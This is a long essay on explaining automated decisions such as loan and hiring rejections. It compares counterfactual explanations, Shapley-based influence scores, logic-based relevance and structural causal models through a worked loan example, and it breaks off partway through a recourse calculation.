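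An explanation would be far too general if it had to cover every way of making the pigeon peck. The best explanation would then be that someone showed the pigeon a red target, fed it, tickled its chin or stimulated its brain electrically. Requiring stability as well doesn't help, because one can attach the necessary background conditions to each item on the list. The result would hold in all circumstances, but no scientist would offer it as an explanation.

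This recipe works well for the lender because it gives a short answer. The cause of the rejection would be that the applicant earned less than 40, or that she owed at least 10 and had spent less than 5 years in the job, which is the lender's rule in reverse. For a model with hundreds of inputs, the list of conditions might be far too long to read. The only short version would then be that her application was one of those the model rejects, which would be true and completely stable but useless as an explanation.

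### Explanations that leave out real causes

Any readable explanation of a large model has to omit inputs that made some difference. One common tool, LIME, runs the model on many altered versions of a case and fits a simple weighted sum that roughly reproduces the model's decisions for cases similar to the original. It then reports the features with the largest weights. Critics regard the result as a rationalisation, because the model does not calculate a weighted sum and its output sometimes differs from LIME's.

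One reply to these critics is that scientists regularly use deliberate falsehoods of this kind, called idealizations. The ideal gas law relates a gas's pressure, volume and temperature by treating its molecules as if they did not interact. Physicists know that the molecules do interact, but ignoring the interactions simplifies the calculation and signals that they hardly matter under ordinary conditions. Biologists who study why vampire bats share food assume an infinite population that reproduces asexually, so they can focus on the long-term benefits of returning favours. Similarly, an applicant might understand a decision better from an explanation that treats minor inputs as having no influence than from a complete one.

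That seems right in principle, but someone still has to decide which causes are safe to ignore. Unlike physicists, who know roughly when the gas law fails, applicants usually have no idea when a simplified explanation is wrong. The rejected loan application is a difficult case because, if the tool tried only small changes to her file, the lender's rule would reject every version. The fitted sum would then give no weight to income, debt or years in the job, so the explanation would be simple but wrong about what she needed to know.

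### Factors a person can change

Franklin-Hall also considers limits based on human interests, including John Campbell's proposal to prefer "control variables", whose values people can presently manipulate. This fits Vaassen's concern with autonomy, because a pathway that nobody can use seems to offer little help in shaping one's life. But "presently" is too strict, since the applicant can still gain three more years in the job by waiting.

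Control also varies from person to person. Vaassen would rather improve his job prospects with an evening course in business English than with a law degree, and most people would probably agree. But family circumstances may make it easier for one person to find a better-paid job than to move to another postcode, and the reverse may be true for someone else. Vaassen therefore doubts that an explanation based on the change the software calculates to be smallest will suit everyone. He would like people to choose from a range of realistic options, but leaves open whether this is feasible.

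Unalterable factors are a more serious problem for this test. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, point out that a candidate can't act on learning that she would have got an interview if she were three years younger. She may still have good reason to want to know. If the law forbids the employer to consider her age, this could be the most important fact about the decision. Even if the law allows it, she can stop paying for courses that won't help.

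### Getting a better decision or overturning the last one

Huang and Grote distinguish recourse, contestation and justification as purposes of explanation. Recourse is what a decision subject can do to get a better decision in future. Contestation means demanding that an institution revoke a past decision because it was wrong. Justification concerns whether the institution should use the model at all, given its effects on everyone.

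A person who seeks recourse normally assumes the decision was sound, while someone who contests a decision suspects an error, which the institution may prefer to hide. Huang and Grote think she has sufficient grounds to contest it without proof if her evidence shows a serious possibility of error and so should trigger a review.

These purposes call for different counterfactual explanations, which state a change to the inputs that would have led to a different decision. Huang and Grote imagine a candidate, Kenji, whom an employer would have hired if he had one more year of experience, and also if he were white. The extra year may count as the smaller change, and he should work on gaining it before he applies again. But to contest the rejection, he needs to know about the effect of his race. Features that employers must not use tend to be hard to change, so one counterfactual is unlikely to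 serve both purposes.

An employer could also tell Kenji about the experience and keep quiet about race. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh call this kind of selection "explanation hacking" and propose giving people whichever explanation best helps them understand why the decision was made. Huang and Grote reply that this isn't enough to let people contest decisions, because Kenji should be able to contest the rejection if he would have been hired as a white man with the same qualifications, even if race was not the main reason for it.

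They do ask that dependence on a forbidden feature be robust enough to trigger a review, but "robust" can't sensibly mean broad here. If race mattered only for applicants with foreign law degrees, its effect would be as narrow as the Twitter handle's, but anyone in that group would have a strong complaint.

### Errors that counterfactuals reveal and miss

The right counterfactual may be only part of a case against a decision. Kyle Behm, who had bipolar disorder, did badly on personality tests when he applied for low-skill service jobs, and the rejections led to a discrimination lawsuit. Huang and Grote argue that his case held only if a better score would have got him an interview. But he also needed to show that his illness had lowered his score and was not relevant to the work. Reports from previous jobs indicated that his illness had not affected his performance. Another candidate with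 the same score and explanation might have no such reports.

Discrimination can also depend on a combination of features. A model might reject a black woman, and changing only her race or only her sex might not alter the decision, but it would accept her if she were a white man. The rejected loan has the same structure, since only two changes together reverse it. Checking every combination of changes to *n* yes-or-no features takes 2<sup>*n*</sup> − 1 tests, which is 3 for two features and 1,023 for ten.

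A counterfactual can sometimes expose a pattern that is reasonable in general but wrong for one person. In another of Huang and Grote's examples, a hospital's model predicts that Yaojun, a vegan, has a high risk of chronic fatigue. It would not have predicted this if he ate meat. Vegan diets often contain less iron, and a lack of iron can cause fatigue. But Yaojun has thalassemia, and patients with thalassemia tend to have too much iron. He can therefore argue that even if the model is right 95 percent of the time, he probably belongs to the other 5 percent. Making this argument requires him to know a good deal about nutrition and his own illness.

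Errors in data are harder to find with counterfactuals. A bank turns down Aisha's mortgage application because its system shows that her debt-to-income ratio is too high. The ratio might be wrong because of a clerical error, an incorrect formula or out-of-date figures. A counterfactual would reveal the error only if it happened to mention the ratio and Aisha then compared it with her own calculation. Huang and Grote think it would be much easier for the bank to show Aisha its record and ask her whether it is correct.

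The mistake is a cause of the rejection, so a full causal explanation would include it. But the figure was mistyped before the model received its inputs, so nobody can discover the mistake by experimenting with the model alone. A traceable record can supply this causal information, which a list of counterfactuals leaves out.

### Letting people test their own counterfactuals

Huang and Grote propose that decision subjects be allowed to test a limited number of their own counterfactuals on the model. Behm could have asked about his personality score and then about his race, rather than receiving only the true but irrelevant explanation that a PhD would have got him the job. This gives the person some of the institution's power to decide which pathways are salient, which makes explanation hacking harder. The limit is meant to protect privacy, because someone with enough answers might reconstruct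 the model or infer sensitive information.

But people may not know what to ask. Huang and Grote compare them to a patient with an unexplained headache who knows her own habits but not which of them matter. They suggest publishing the features that matter most on average, and providing case workers who have legal, statistical and practical expertise.

The loan example suggests that a case worker could make a big difference. An applicant with three queries would probably change one entry at a time and get only rejections. A case worker could tell her to change her income, debt and years in the job together first, which produces an approval. If she then puts her years in the job back to 2, she is still approved, but if she also puts her debt back to 12, she is rejected. From these three queries, she would learn that an income of 40 and a debt of 9 are enough.

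Case workers cost money, and institutions may object that the answers give away business secrets. People who are already well off may also find it easier to adjust their applications to whatever the model rewards. Huang and Grote do not say to what extent these drawbacks are acceptable.

### Whether to use the system at all

One person's counterfactuals are much less informative about whether a lender should use its model. Huang and Grote note that a model may perform similarly across groups and still discriminate against an individual, and that one suspicious result does not establish discrimination against a group. They leave most reliability checking to experts, who look at a model's overall record.

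Dancy (2023), in *Transparency*, argues that to justify using an algorithm to decide how to treat others, we always need to know how accurate it is and how it distributes the risk of error. If it predicts what the decision subject will do, such as whether she will repay a loan, we also need to know which facts influence the prediction. Dancy thinks we can find this out by adjusting the inputs, without analyzing the code. Vaassen, however, allows that judging reliability and fairness may require examining the algorithm's inner workings.

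Someone can know which facts influence a prediction without knowing whether those facts should influence it. Supporters of an approach called design publicity want institutions to disclose a system's goal, how its designers turned that goal into something measurable, and how well the system performs. They also want proof that institutions apply the same rules to everyone.

The choice of a measure can matter a lot. An airline that wants to predict which customers it will lose could count as lost everyone who brings in no revenue for a year, or only those who also take no flights. The second definition would leave out people who flew on free promotional tickets. Similarly, the designers of a system that scans faces for terrorists at a stadium have to decide whether turning away an innocent fan is as bad as letting a terrorist in.

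A list of influential features would not reveal these choices. A causal explanation could include them, because they are also causes of the outcomes: other choices would have produced a different system. Whether the choices were good is a separate question. Knowing the design is also not enough for planning. The student who faces GOV-1 already knows that its goal is to select good candidates for government jobs, but still doesn't know what to study.

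### Whether a single test could be enough

No single test on this list can determine which pathways are worth knowing. If we kept only pathways with broad effects, we would miss a narrow racial effect that one applicant could take to court. Her race would also be excluded altogether under a test of control, because she can't change it. Describing causes at the level of inputs and outputs helps her plan, but it may hide a clerical error that she needs to contest.

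How useful it is to know a pathway depends on whom the explanation is for and what she wants to do with it. Once these are specified, the answer is much less a matter of opinion. If the applicant wants a loan next year, can earn 40 by then and can pay off part of her debt, but expects to change jobs, she needs to know about the pathway through income and debt.

Vaassen defines transparency relative to a person, but the definition seems to need a purpose as well. A letter that set out both routes to approval would make the decision quite transparent to the applicant if she wanted to reapply. It would give her almost no help in judging whether the lender was right to set the income threshold at 40.

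## Formal measures of how much each input influences a decision

The lender can list every route to approval in a letter because its model has only three thresholds, but this is not feasible for a model with hundreds of inputs. Researchers often summarise such a model by giving each input a number that measures its influence, meaning how much intervening on that input changes some feature of the algorithm's behaviour. A decision subject can then see which inputs mattered most, but different definitions of influence can rank the inputs to a single decision differently.

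### Randomizing one input

Datta and colleagues call their measure quantitative input influence. It starts from a quantity of interest, which is whatever aspect of the system's behaviour someone wants to explain. For the moving company in their example, it is the share of women whom the hiring algorithm accepts. An analyst calculates that share from the real applications. She then replaces one entry on every application, such as gender, with a random value from the whole pool of applicants, leaves the other entries alone, and calculates the share again. The influence of the input is the difference this makes:

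influence of input *i* on *Q* = *Q*(real data) − *Q*(data with *i* replaced at random)

After the replacement, a woman's application may list her as male regardless of how much she can lift. The gender entry therefore no longer correlates with lifting ability, so any change in the share of women accepted must come from the entry itself.

In the example, the algorithm accepts 20 percent of women. Randomizing gender leaves this share unchanged, so gender has no influence on it. Randomizing lifting ability increases women's hiring by 20 percent, so lifting ability does influence the share. Its influence is negative under the formula because women's actual values for lifting ability lower their chances. The company may still be treating women unfairly, for example if it demands far more strength than the job requires.

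An input can also have zero influence on a group's share and still affect individual decisions. If changing the gender entry got some women hired and others rejected, the two effects could cancel out. Datta and colleagues avoid this in another version of the measure by taking one person's decision as the quantity of interest. They calculate how likely a random replacement of the input is to change that decision, then average the result over everyone.

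They used this version to compare pairs of models trained on census data to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year. One model in each pair had gender as an input and the other did not. They also calculated the mutual information between gender and the output, a standard measure of how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. For logistic regression, a simple type of model, the mutual information was 0.045 with gender included and 0.043 without it, so it barely distinguished the two models. The influence of gender fell from 0.036 to 0.

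The quantity of interest can also be the gap between two groups. In the census data, marital status had more influence than sex on the gap between men's and women's results, which suggests that it was acting as a proxy for sex. Using an input that correlates with race can also reduce a racial gap. In a model that predicted arrests, drug history correlated with race, but randomizing it widened the gap between racial groups.

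### Inputs that matter only in combination

No single change would get the rejected applicant a loan, so this measure gives each of her inputs an influence of zero. Datta and colleagues found that no single input had any influence on the outcome for more than half of the 19,537 people they evaluated in the census data.

They therefore define the influence of a set of inputs as the difference it makes to replace them all at once. The replacement values all come from one randomly chosen person, so an income and a debt that go together in real life stay together. The marginal influence of an input is the extra difference it makes when added to a set already being replaced.

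Suppose the replacements come from an approved applicant with an income of 50, a debt of 5, a different postcode and 6 years in the job. Replacing only the rejected applicant's debt changes nothing, so its marginal influence is 0. If the analyst has already replaced her income, replacing her debt as well turns the rejection into an approval, so its marginal influence is 1. If the analyst has already replaced both her income and her years in the job, the application is already approved, and the marginal influence of debt is 0 again. The marginal influence of debt depends on which other inputs have already been replaced, so expressing it as one number requires some kind of average.

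### The Shapley value

Datta and colleagues use an average that Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 to divide the earnings of a group fairly among its members. The members enter a room one at a time in random order, and each receives the amount that their arrival adds to what the people in the room can earn together. A member's Shapley value is their average payment over all possible orders. If *v*(*S*) is what a set *S* can earn and there are *n* members, the value for member *i* is

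Σ [ |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ *v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*) ]

where the sum runs over every set *S* that leaves out *i*. The fraction is the proportion of orders in which exactly the members of *S* arrive before *i*.

To apply this to an algorithm, we treat the inputs as the members and the influence of a set of inputs as its earnings. For the rejected applicant, *v*(*S*) is 1 if replacing the inputs in *S* with the approved applicant's entries reverses the rejection, and 0 otherwise. Postcode never affects the decision, so we can leave it out and list the six orders of the other inputs.

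| Order of replacement | Input that reverses the rejection |
|---|---|
| Income, debt, years | Debt |
| Income, years, debt | Years |
| Debt, income, years | Income |
| Debt, years, income | Income |
| Years, income, debt | Income |
| Years, debt, income | Income |

Income reverses the rejection in four of the six orders, while debt and years in the job each reverse it in one. The scores are therefore 2/3 for income, 1/6 each for debt and years in the job, and 0 for postcode.

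The main argument for this average is that it is the only one to meet certain conditions, called axioms. Shapley's original axioms are:

- Symmetry: two inputs that always make the same difference get the same score.
- Dummy: an input that never makes a difference gets 0.
- Efficiency: the scores add up to the influence of all the inputs together, which is 1 in the lender's case.
- Additivity: if one adds two quantities of interest together, each input's score is the sum of its scores for the two.

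Datta and colleagues see little intuitive reason for additivity when measuring influence. They prefer a later result that replaces the dummy and additivity axioms with monotonicity. Under monotonicity, an input that adds at least as much to every set in one situation as in another must score at least as high in the first. Only the Shapley value satisfies symmetry, efficiency and monotonicity.

In an earlier paper, *Influence in Classification via Cooperative Game Theory*, Datta, Datta and colleagues (2015) assumed a kind of symmetry: relabelling an input's values, such as swapping "male" and "female" throughout the data, should leave all scores unchanged. They proved that any measure with this symmetry that also satisfies the dummy and additivity axioms gives every input a score of 0. The proof splits an algorithm into many tiny ones, each of which accepts only one exact profile. Adding the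 tiny algorithms for profiles that differ only in gender produces an algorithm that ignores gender, so gender's scores in them must add up to 0. These scores are equal by symmetry, so each is 0. The result does not apply to Shapley scores because "replaced" and "not replaced" are not interchangeable labels.

The Banzhaf index, another measure from the study of voting power, gives equal weight to every set of inputs rather than to every order. For the rejected applicant, it assigns 3/4 to income and 1/4 each to debt and years, which add up to more than 1. Datta and colleagues admit that the choice of average reflects a normative view about which contributions count, and that neither measure accounts for which changes are possible or desirable.

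They also calculated Shapley scores for individual people. Mr. X, a 23-year-old man from Vietnam, had capital gains of over $14,000, but a model trained on the census data classified him as a low earner. Only 2.1 percent of people with gains above $10,000 had low incomes, so he might have suspected that the model classified him this way because of his ethnicity or country of origin. According to the scores, the main influences were instead his marital status, his position in the household and his education. A different model predicted that Mr. Z had been arrested, although he had no history of smoking or drug use. The most influential inputs in his case were race, age and gender.

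### The choice of comparison

The rejected applicant's scores depend on whose entries replace hers. The table shows her scores with other comparison applicants, all from a different postcode.

| Comparison applicant (income, debt, years) | Income | Debt | Years in job | Postcode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50, 5, 6 (approved) | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 0 |
| 50, 5, 2 (approved) | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |
| 50, 15, 6 (approved) | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
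| 35, 5, 6 (rejected) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All of these scores are correct, but they measure different things. The scores in the row with 2 years in the job show why the lender rejected this applicant but approved someone who had been in their job just as long. Because both had the same number of years in the job, that input gets a score of 0, even though three more years, combined with other changes, would have led to approval.

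If the replacements come from the whole pool of applicants, each input's score is the average of its scores across these comparisons. The scores then add up to the share of applicants who got a different decision. If the lender approved only one applicant in a hundred, the rejected applicant's scores would add up to 0.01, and she might conclude that nothing about her application had mattered much.

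Datta and colleagues suggest choosing the comparison to fit the question. If someone asks why the system treated her differently from a particular person, the measure should replace her inputs with that person's. Watson (2021), in *Explaining Black Box Algorithms*, goes further and fits the comparison to what the decision subject wants. He imagines two patients, Bert and Ernie, with identical medical data. Both want to reduce their risk of diabetes, but Bert doesn't want to eat fewer carbohydrates and Ernie doesn't want to eat less fat. Watson calculates a separate set of scores for each patient, using comparisons relevant to his preferences.

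This flexibility is also open to abuse. An employer who had marked down a black candidate because of his race could compare him with a successful black candidate. Because both candidates have the same entry for race, swapping it would change nothing, and race would get a score of 0. A score is therefore hard to trust if the institution that made the decision also chose the comparison and did not disclose it.

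### Correlated inputs

The most popular software for calculating Shapley scores is SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017. It takes the difference between a model's output for one person and its average output, and divides that difference among the inputs. This requires estimating the expected output when only some of the person's inputs are known. Interventional scores fill in the missing inputs with values from everyone in the data, while conditional scores use only people who share the known values. The two methods give the same scores when the inputs are unrelated, which is rare in real data.

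Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, illustrate the difference with an algorithm that uses only one of two inputs that always have the same value. Suppose a lender approves everyone with a high income and nobody else. Half of the applicants have high incomes, and they all live in the north of the city, while everyone else lives in the south. For an applicant with a high income, the output is 1 and the average output is 1/2, which leaves 1/2 to divide between income and postcode.

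Interventional scores give income 1/2 and postcode 0, while conditional scores give each 1/4. Every applicant who lives in the north has a high income, so learning her postcode raises the expected output from 1/2 to 1, just as learning her income would. Conditional scores therefore give postcode half of the credit, even though the lender could delete it from its files without changing any decision.

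Janzing and colleagues conclude that interventional scores are the right ones. They regard an algorithm's inputs as causes of its output, so they think a score should measure the effect of intervening on an input. Lundberg and Lee had defined SHAP with conditional scores but approximated them with interventional ones, which are easier to calculate. Janzing and colleagues think the approximation was better than the definition, and that attempts to make the software follow the definition more closely made it worse.

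They supported this argument with experiments on models that add up weighted inputs, where they could calculate the correct score for each input exactly. Interventional scores came much closer to it than conditional scores did. However, they defined the correct score as an input's weight multiplied by its distance from its average, which is the interventional score for such models. Someone who favoured conditional scores would not accept that standard, so the experiments add little to the argument.

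The main argument for conditional scores is that an input can matter indirectly. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) reports that some researchers want a measure to credit an input that has no effect of its own but correlates with one that does, while others find this paradoxical. A regulator who worries that a lender has replaced race with postcode may want a measure that reflects the connection, but she can get one without conditional scores. She can take the gap in approval rates between racial groups as her quantity of interest and measure each input's influence on it. This will identify postcode as an influence without crediting inputs that the lender never uses.

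Interventional scores have a more serious weakness, which the same paper discusses. Mixing one person's entries with another's can produce an impossible person, such as a 20-year-old with 30 years in the same job. The model's output for that person may be arbitrary, because its training data contained nobody similar, but it still goes into the average. Conditional scores avoid this problem but require a model of how the inputs relate to one another. One proposed compromise restricts interventional scores to realistic combinations, and *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) proposes another that accounts for how some inputs cause others.

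Different types of score can be used for different purposes. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) considers interventional scores natural for debugging and causal reasoning, and conditional scores natural for measuring how well an input predicts the output. It recommends that anyone who publishes Shapley scores say which type they calculated. For transparency in Vaassen's sense, interventional scores are clearly better, since a person who relied on conditional ones might move to the north of the city to get a loan. Conditional scores would be more useful to someone who only wanted to guess the lender's decisions and knew where each applicant lived.

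### Different rules with the same scores

A second lender might approve an application if income is at least 40, or if debt is under 10 and the applicant has spent at least 5 years in the job. It too would reject the applicant with an income of 30, a debt of 12 and 2 years in the job. Compared with the approved applicant, who has an income of 50, a debt of 5 and 6 years in the job, her scores are 2/3 for income, 1/6 for debt and 1/6 for years, the same as at the first lender. But raising her income to 40 would be enough to get the loan at the second lender and not at the first. She therefore can't tell from her scores, even if they are perfectly accurate, which kind of lender she is dealing with.

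Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that this problem is very general. Their theorem covers every scoring method that is complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the output and a baseline, such as the average output. It is linear if, when a model just adds up separate effects of its inputs, each input's score depends only on that input's effect. SHAP has both properties, and so does Datta and colleagues' Shapley measure when it divides up one person's output.

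The theorem concerns someone who wants to know how a model would respond if one input changed by a limited amount, such as whether a higher income would raise or lower an applicant's chances. For any two answers she is trying to decide between, there are two models that behave in these two ways near the applicant's actual income but give that income the same score. The researchers construct them by adjusting how the models behave further away, which affects the scores but not the answer to her question. As a result, no method of inferring answers from scores can guarantee her a better than even chance of correctly recognising each kind of behaviour.

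This result applies only to fairly flexible models, such as neural networks of reasonable size. It does not cover models that only add up weighted inputs, for which most scoring methods work well. It also describes the worst case, and the methods might do better on the models people actually train. To test this, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets, including one on credit approval. They used several methods to predict whether raising an input would increase the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the input. SHAP was close to random guessing in almost every test. Simpler methods that use only the model's behaviour near the case, such as LIME, sometimes did much better on tables of data, but every method was about as good as chance on images.

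People do draw the kind of conclusion that the theorem shows is unreliable. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials in which researchers took Shapley values close to zero to mean that a criterion for admitting patients had no effect on the trial's results. That doesn't follow in general, because a score near zero can also result from large effects in opposite directions.

Their alternative is to query the model directly. They estimate that about 20,000 runs would be enough to detect whether small changes in any of ten inputs affect the model's output, with no false alarms and a success rate above 90 percent, provided that the output can't jump suddenly. That is feasible for a company with its own model.

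Influence scores therefore do not satisfy Vaassen's causal definition. Someone who knows all her influence scores can rank the causes, but she may not know how they combine.

### Credit for inputs that could not have changed the outcome

Researchers who use formal logic to explain models offer another criticism. In *Explainability is NOT a Game*, Marques-Silva and Huang (2023) call an input relevant to a decision if it belongs to a set of inputs that guarantees the outcome but would no longer do so if any input were removed. At the original lender, an income of 30 guarantees the applicant's rejection by itself. A debt of 12 and 2 years in the job also guarantee it together, but neither does alone. Income, debt and years in the job are therefore all relevant, and postcode is not.

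They describe a small model with four yes-or-no inputs and a case in which three of them guarantee the output. The fourth is irrelevant, but its Shapley score of 0.17 is larger in magnitude than the −0.12 that each of the others scores. They then checked all models with four yes-or-no inputs and a yes-or-no output, except the two that always give the same answer. In 62 percent of these 65,534 models, an irrelevant input outscored a relevant one in at least one case.

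That figure makes the problem sound more common than it is, because a model counts as having the problem if it occurs in just one of the model's 16 cases. By their own count, the problem arose in about 10 percent of all cases. An irrelevant input had the largest score in only about 1 case in 600.

A score for an irrelevant input can still be meaningful. Suppose the original lender rejects an applicant purely because of her income. She has an income of 30, a debt of 5 and 6 years in the job. If we compare her with a rejected applicant who has an income of 50, a debt of 12 and 2 years in the job, her scores are 2/3 for income and −1/3 each for debt and years in the job. The minus signs mean that her debt and years in the job counted in her favour. This is true of the lender's rule, and she might be glad to know it, although no change to either would have got her a loan.

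*Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) gives an example that is harder to defend. A model has two inputs, each equally likely to be 0 or 1.

| Input A | Input B | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 0 | 0 | −0.5 |

Suppose that both inputs are 1, so the output is 1. Changing A alone would change the output, but changing B alone would not. The average output is 0.75. Learning that A is 1 raises the expected output by 0.25 if we don't yet know B and lowers it by 0.25 if we do, which averages to a score of 0 for A. Learning that B is 1 raises the expected output by 0.5 if we don't yet know A and has no effect if we do, which averages to a score of 0.25 for B. Choosing between interventional and conditional scores does not change this result, because the two are the same when the inputs are unrelated.

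*The Explanation Game* (2025) attributes such failures entirely to the quantity the scores divide among the inputs, not to Shapley's method of dividing it. Létoffé and colleagues therefore keep the Shapley value but replace the expected output with a value that is 1 for a set of inputs if fixing them guarantees the outcome, and 0 otherwise. In the example above, A then scores 1 and B scores 0. *Rigorous Feature Importance Scores based on Shapley Value and Banzhaf Index* (2025) proposes a related measure, which scores an input by how many outcome-changing alterations become impossible once it is fixed.

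For the rejected loan applicant, the corrected scores are again 2/3 for income, 1/6 for debt, 1/6 for years and 0 for postcode. Their advantage is that nobody has to choose a comparison applicant. But they are also the same at the second lender, so they give her no more help in deciding what to do.

Létoffé and colleagues compared their corrected scores with SHAP's on eleven datasets, rating the similarity of the two rankings from 0 to 1. The average similarity was 0.84 on a dataset of iris flowers, 0.7 on another dataset, and 0 on images of handwritten digits, so their claim of "essentially no correlation" is overstated. For complex models, their software uses only a sample of cases to check whether a set of inputs guarantees the outcome, so the guarantee may fail outside the sample.

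It might be better to give people sets of causes instead of scores. Reyd, Diaconescu and Dessalles (*Searching for Actual Causes*, 2025) point out that users typically want to know which facts brought about their own outcome, and that a list of weighted contributions doesn't yet explain this. They use Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl's definition, on which a set of facts caused an outcome if changing those facts, possibly while holding others fixed, would have prevented it, and changing only some of them would not. Unlike the scores, these sets distinguish the two lenders. At the original lender, the rejection has two causes: income together with debt, and income together with years in the job. At the second lender, one cause is income alone, and the other is debt together with years in the job.

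Finding them is an NP-complete problem, which means that no known method is fast in every case. Reyd and colleagues offer faster algorithms that find approximate answers. Even an exact answer could be a very long list, and somebody would again have to decide which items were worth telling the applicant.

### Testing from outside

All of these measures except some of the logical ones require only black-box access and a set of real cases. Datta and colleagues found the calculations feasible because a random sample of replacements gives nearly the same answer as trying all of them. With 37,000 samples, the chance that an estimate is off by more than 0.01 is below 5 percent. On an ordinary computer, computing all the Shapley scores for one person took less than ten seconds for most types of model and about 42 minutes for one slow type.

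Publishing scores could reveal information about the people whose data was used to calculate them. Datta and colleagues address this by adding a little random noise, which hardly affects most measures. It matters more when measuring how inputs influence the gap between a small group and everyone else. For a group of 311 Native Americans in the census data, the noise would make the result useless about 8 percent of the time, while for larger groups this would almost never happen. The reports would therefore be least reliable for some of the people with the most reason to suspect discrimination.

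In 2019, Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, raised a more fundamental objection to explaining opaque models from outside. She argued that an explanation that matched a model perfectly would be the model itself, so a simpler one must be wrong in some cases. If it agrees with the model 90 percent of the time, it is wrong about one person in ten. Even when it agrees, it may rely on different inputs and so misstate how the model works. For high-stakes decisions, she recommends models that people can understand directly.

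Her objection is strongest against methods that approximate the model with a simpler one, as LIME does. An influence score instead summarises the model's own outputs, so apart from sampling error it describes the model's behaviour accurately. Readers can still draw false conclusions from it, as the applicant would if she took a score of 2/3 to mean that a higher income was enough.

Vaassen replies to such worries that a method only has to be reliable where people use it. That is a sensible standard, but influence scores do not always meet it. They work well for finding out whether a hiring system uses gender, because replacing the gender entry and counting the changed decisions tests this directly. They are much less reliable as advice, judging by Bilodeau and colleagues' experiments. An applicant who wants to know whether an income of 40 would be enough would do better to ask the lender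 to rerun her application with that figure.

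## Counterfactual advice and the causal links between inputs

If the lender reran the rejected application with an income of 40 and a debt of 9, the algorithm would approve it. This is a fact about causes inside the algorithm, and an employee can establish it by typing in two numbers. The applicant has to change her actual circumstances, for example by finding a better-paid job, and any action she takes may change several of the lender's inputs at once. How an action changes the inputs depends on causes in the world, which nobody can discover by experimenting with the algorithm. Someone who wants to advise her has to know how her actions would affect the inputs as well as how the inputs affect the decision.

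### The nearest approved application

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed that institutions give people counterfactual explanations of automated decisions. For example, a lender might tell an applicant with an income of £30,000 that it would have offered her a loan if she had earned £45,000 and everything else had been the same.

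Usually many different changes would reverse a decision, so Wachter and colleagues look for the smallest. Let *x* be the person's actual inputs, *f* the algorithm, *y′* the decision she wants, and *d* a measure of the distance between two sets of inputs. The explanation is the *x′* that solves this problem:

minimise *d*(*x*, *x′*) subject to *f*(*x′*) = *y′*

In practice they minimise λ(*f*(*x′*) − *y′*)² + *d*(*x*, *x′*) and keep raising the penalty λ until the output is close enough to the target. This resembles training a model, except that they adjust the inputs and keep the model's weights fixed.

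They suggest measuring the distance by dividing the change in each input by that input's median absolute deviation, which is how far a typical person's value is from the median, and adding up the results. A change then counts for less if people vary a lot on that input. This measure also tends to produce explanations that change only a few inputs, which makes them easier to read.

The choice of distance measure can greatly change the counterfactual. Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grades and entrance exam scores, then asked what changes to these inputs would give each student an average prediction. One student had a grade average of 2.7 and an exam score of 18.3. When they measured distance by adding up squared differences, the nearest counterfactual had an exam score of 20.6 and an impossible grade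 average of 8.4. With their preferred measure, the grade average stayed the same and the exam score rose to 34.9.

The rejected loan applicant needs 10 more income and either 3 less debt or 3 more years in the job. Suppose the median absolute deviation is 6 for debt and 2 for years. The change in debt then counts as 3/6 = 0.5 and the change in years as 3/2 = 1.5, so the recommended change is to pay off debt. Another lender with the same rule but the two deviations reversed would advise her to spend more years in the job instead, because of differences between other people's finances.

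### Whose effort counts

Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, criticise such distances as somewhat arbitrary for the person who has to act. They would rather measure how much money, effort or time a change takes, which distance often reflects poorly. Beretta (2026), in *Towards Realistic Models of Change*, imagines a bank that tells two people, one earning $8,000 a month and the other $1,200, to increase their salaries by $700 a month. Comparing percentiles instead of dollars addresses this problem, but it still treats a rise in salary as no harder than an equal fall.

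Rudin also argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) that an explanation should give the applicant the action she would find least burdensome. Lenders rarely know which action that is. The applicant may not know either, since she may learn that a raise is hard to get only after trying for one. Rudin therefore doubts that counterfactual explanations are enough for high-stakes decisions.

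Wachter and colleagues, like Vaassen, would often offer the applicant several options and let her choose. Their method makes this easy, since searches that start from different random points can end at different answers. Two options are enough to cover the lender's three-threshold rule. A lender with a larger model still has to decide which options to mention, and Barocas and colleagues warn that it may decide in its own interest. For example, it could tell the applicant how to qualify for a high-interest loan without mentioning that a different change would qualify her for a cheaper one.

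A well-meaning lender could offer the applicant better options if it knew about her health, family and plans. Barocas and colleagues call this an autonomy paradox, because collecting that information would intrude on her privacy and so undermine the autonomy that the explanation should support. Letting her reject options seems better than having the lender guess what she wants.

Even a list of every option describes only the end state the applicant must reach. Beretta gives the example of a student who failed a multiple-choice exam and learns that he would have passed if he had answered A to question 3 and B to question 6. This counterfactual explanation is correct but almost useless for a retake next week, because he needs to be told to study derivatives and integrals.

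### Structural causal models

In *Algorithmic Recourse*, Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020) argue that advice should consist of actions, and that choosing them requires a structural causal model. This model has one equation for each variable, which gives the variable's value as a function of its direct causes and a background term. The background term stands for everything else about the person that affects that value.

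In their example, people save 30 percent of their salaries, so the equation for savings is

savings = 0.3 × salary + background

The bank lends to anyone whose salary plus five times their savings is at least $225,000. An applicant with a salary of $75,000 and savings of $25,000 reaches only $200,000. If we change one input and hold the other fixed, she needs either $5,000 more in savings or $25,000 more in salary.

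A raise would also increase her savings, however. The effect of a $10,000 raise can be worked out in three steps:

1. Find her background term from what she has now. Her salary accounts for 0.3 × $75,000 = $22,500 of her savings, so the background term is the remaining $2,500.
2. Replace the equation for salary with the result of the action, a salary of $85,000.
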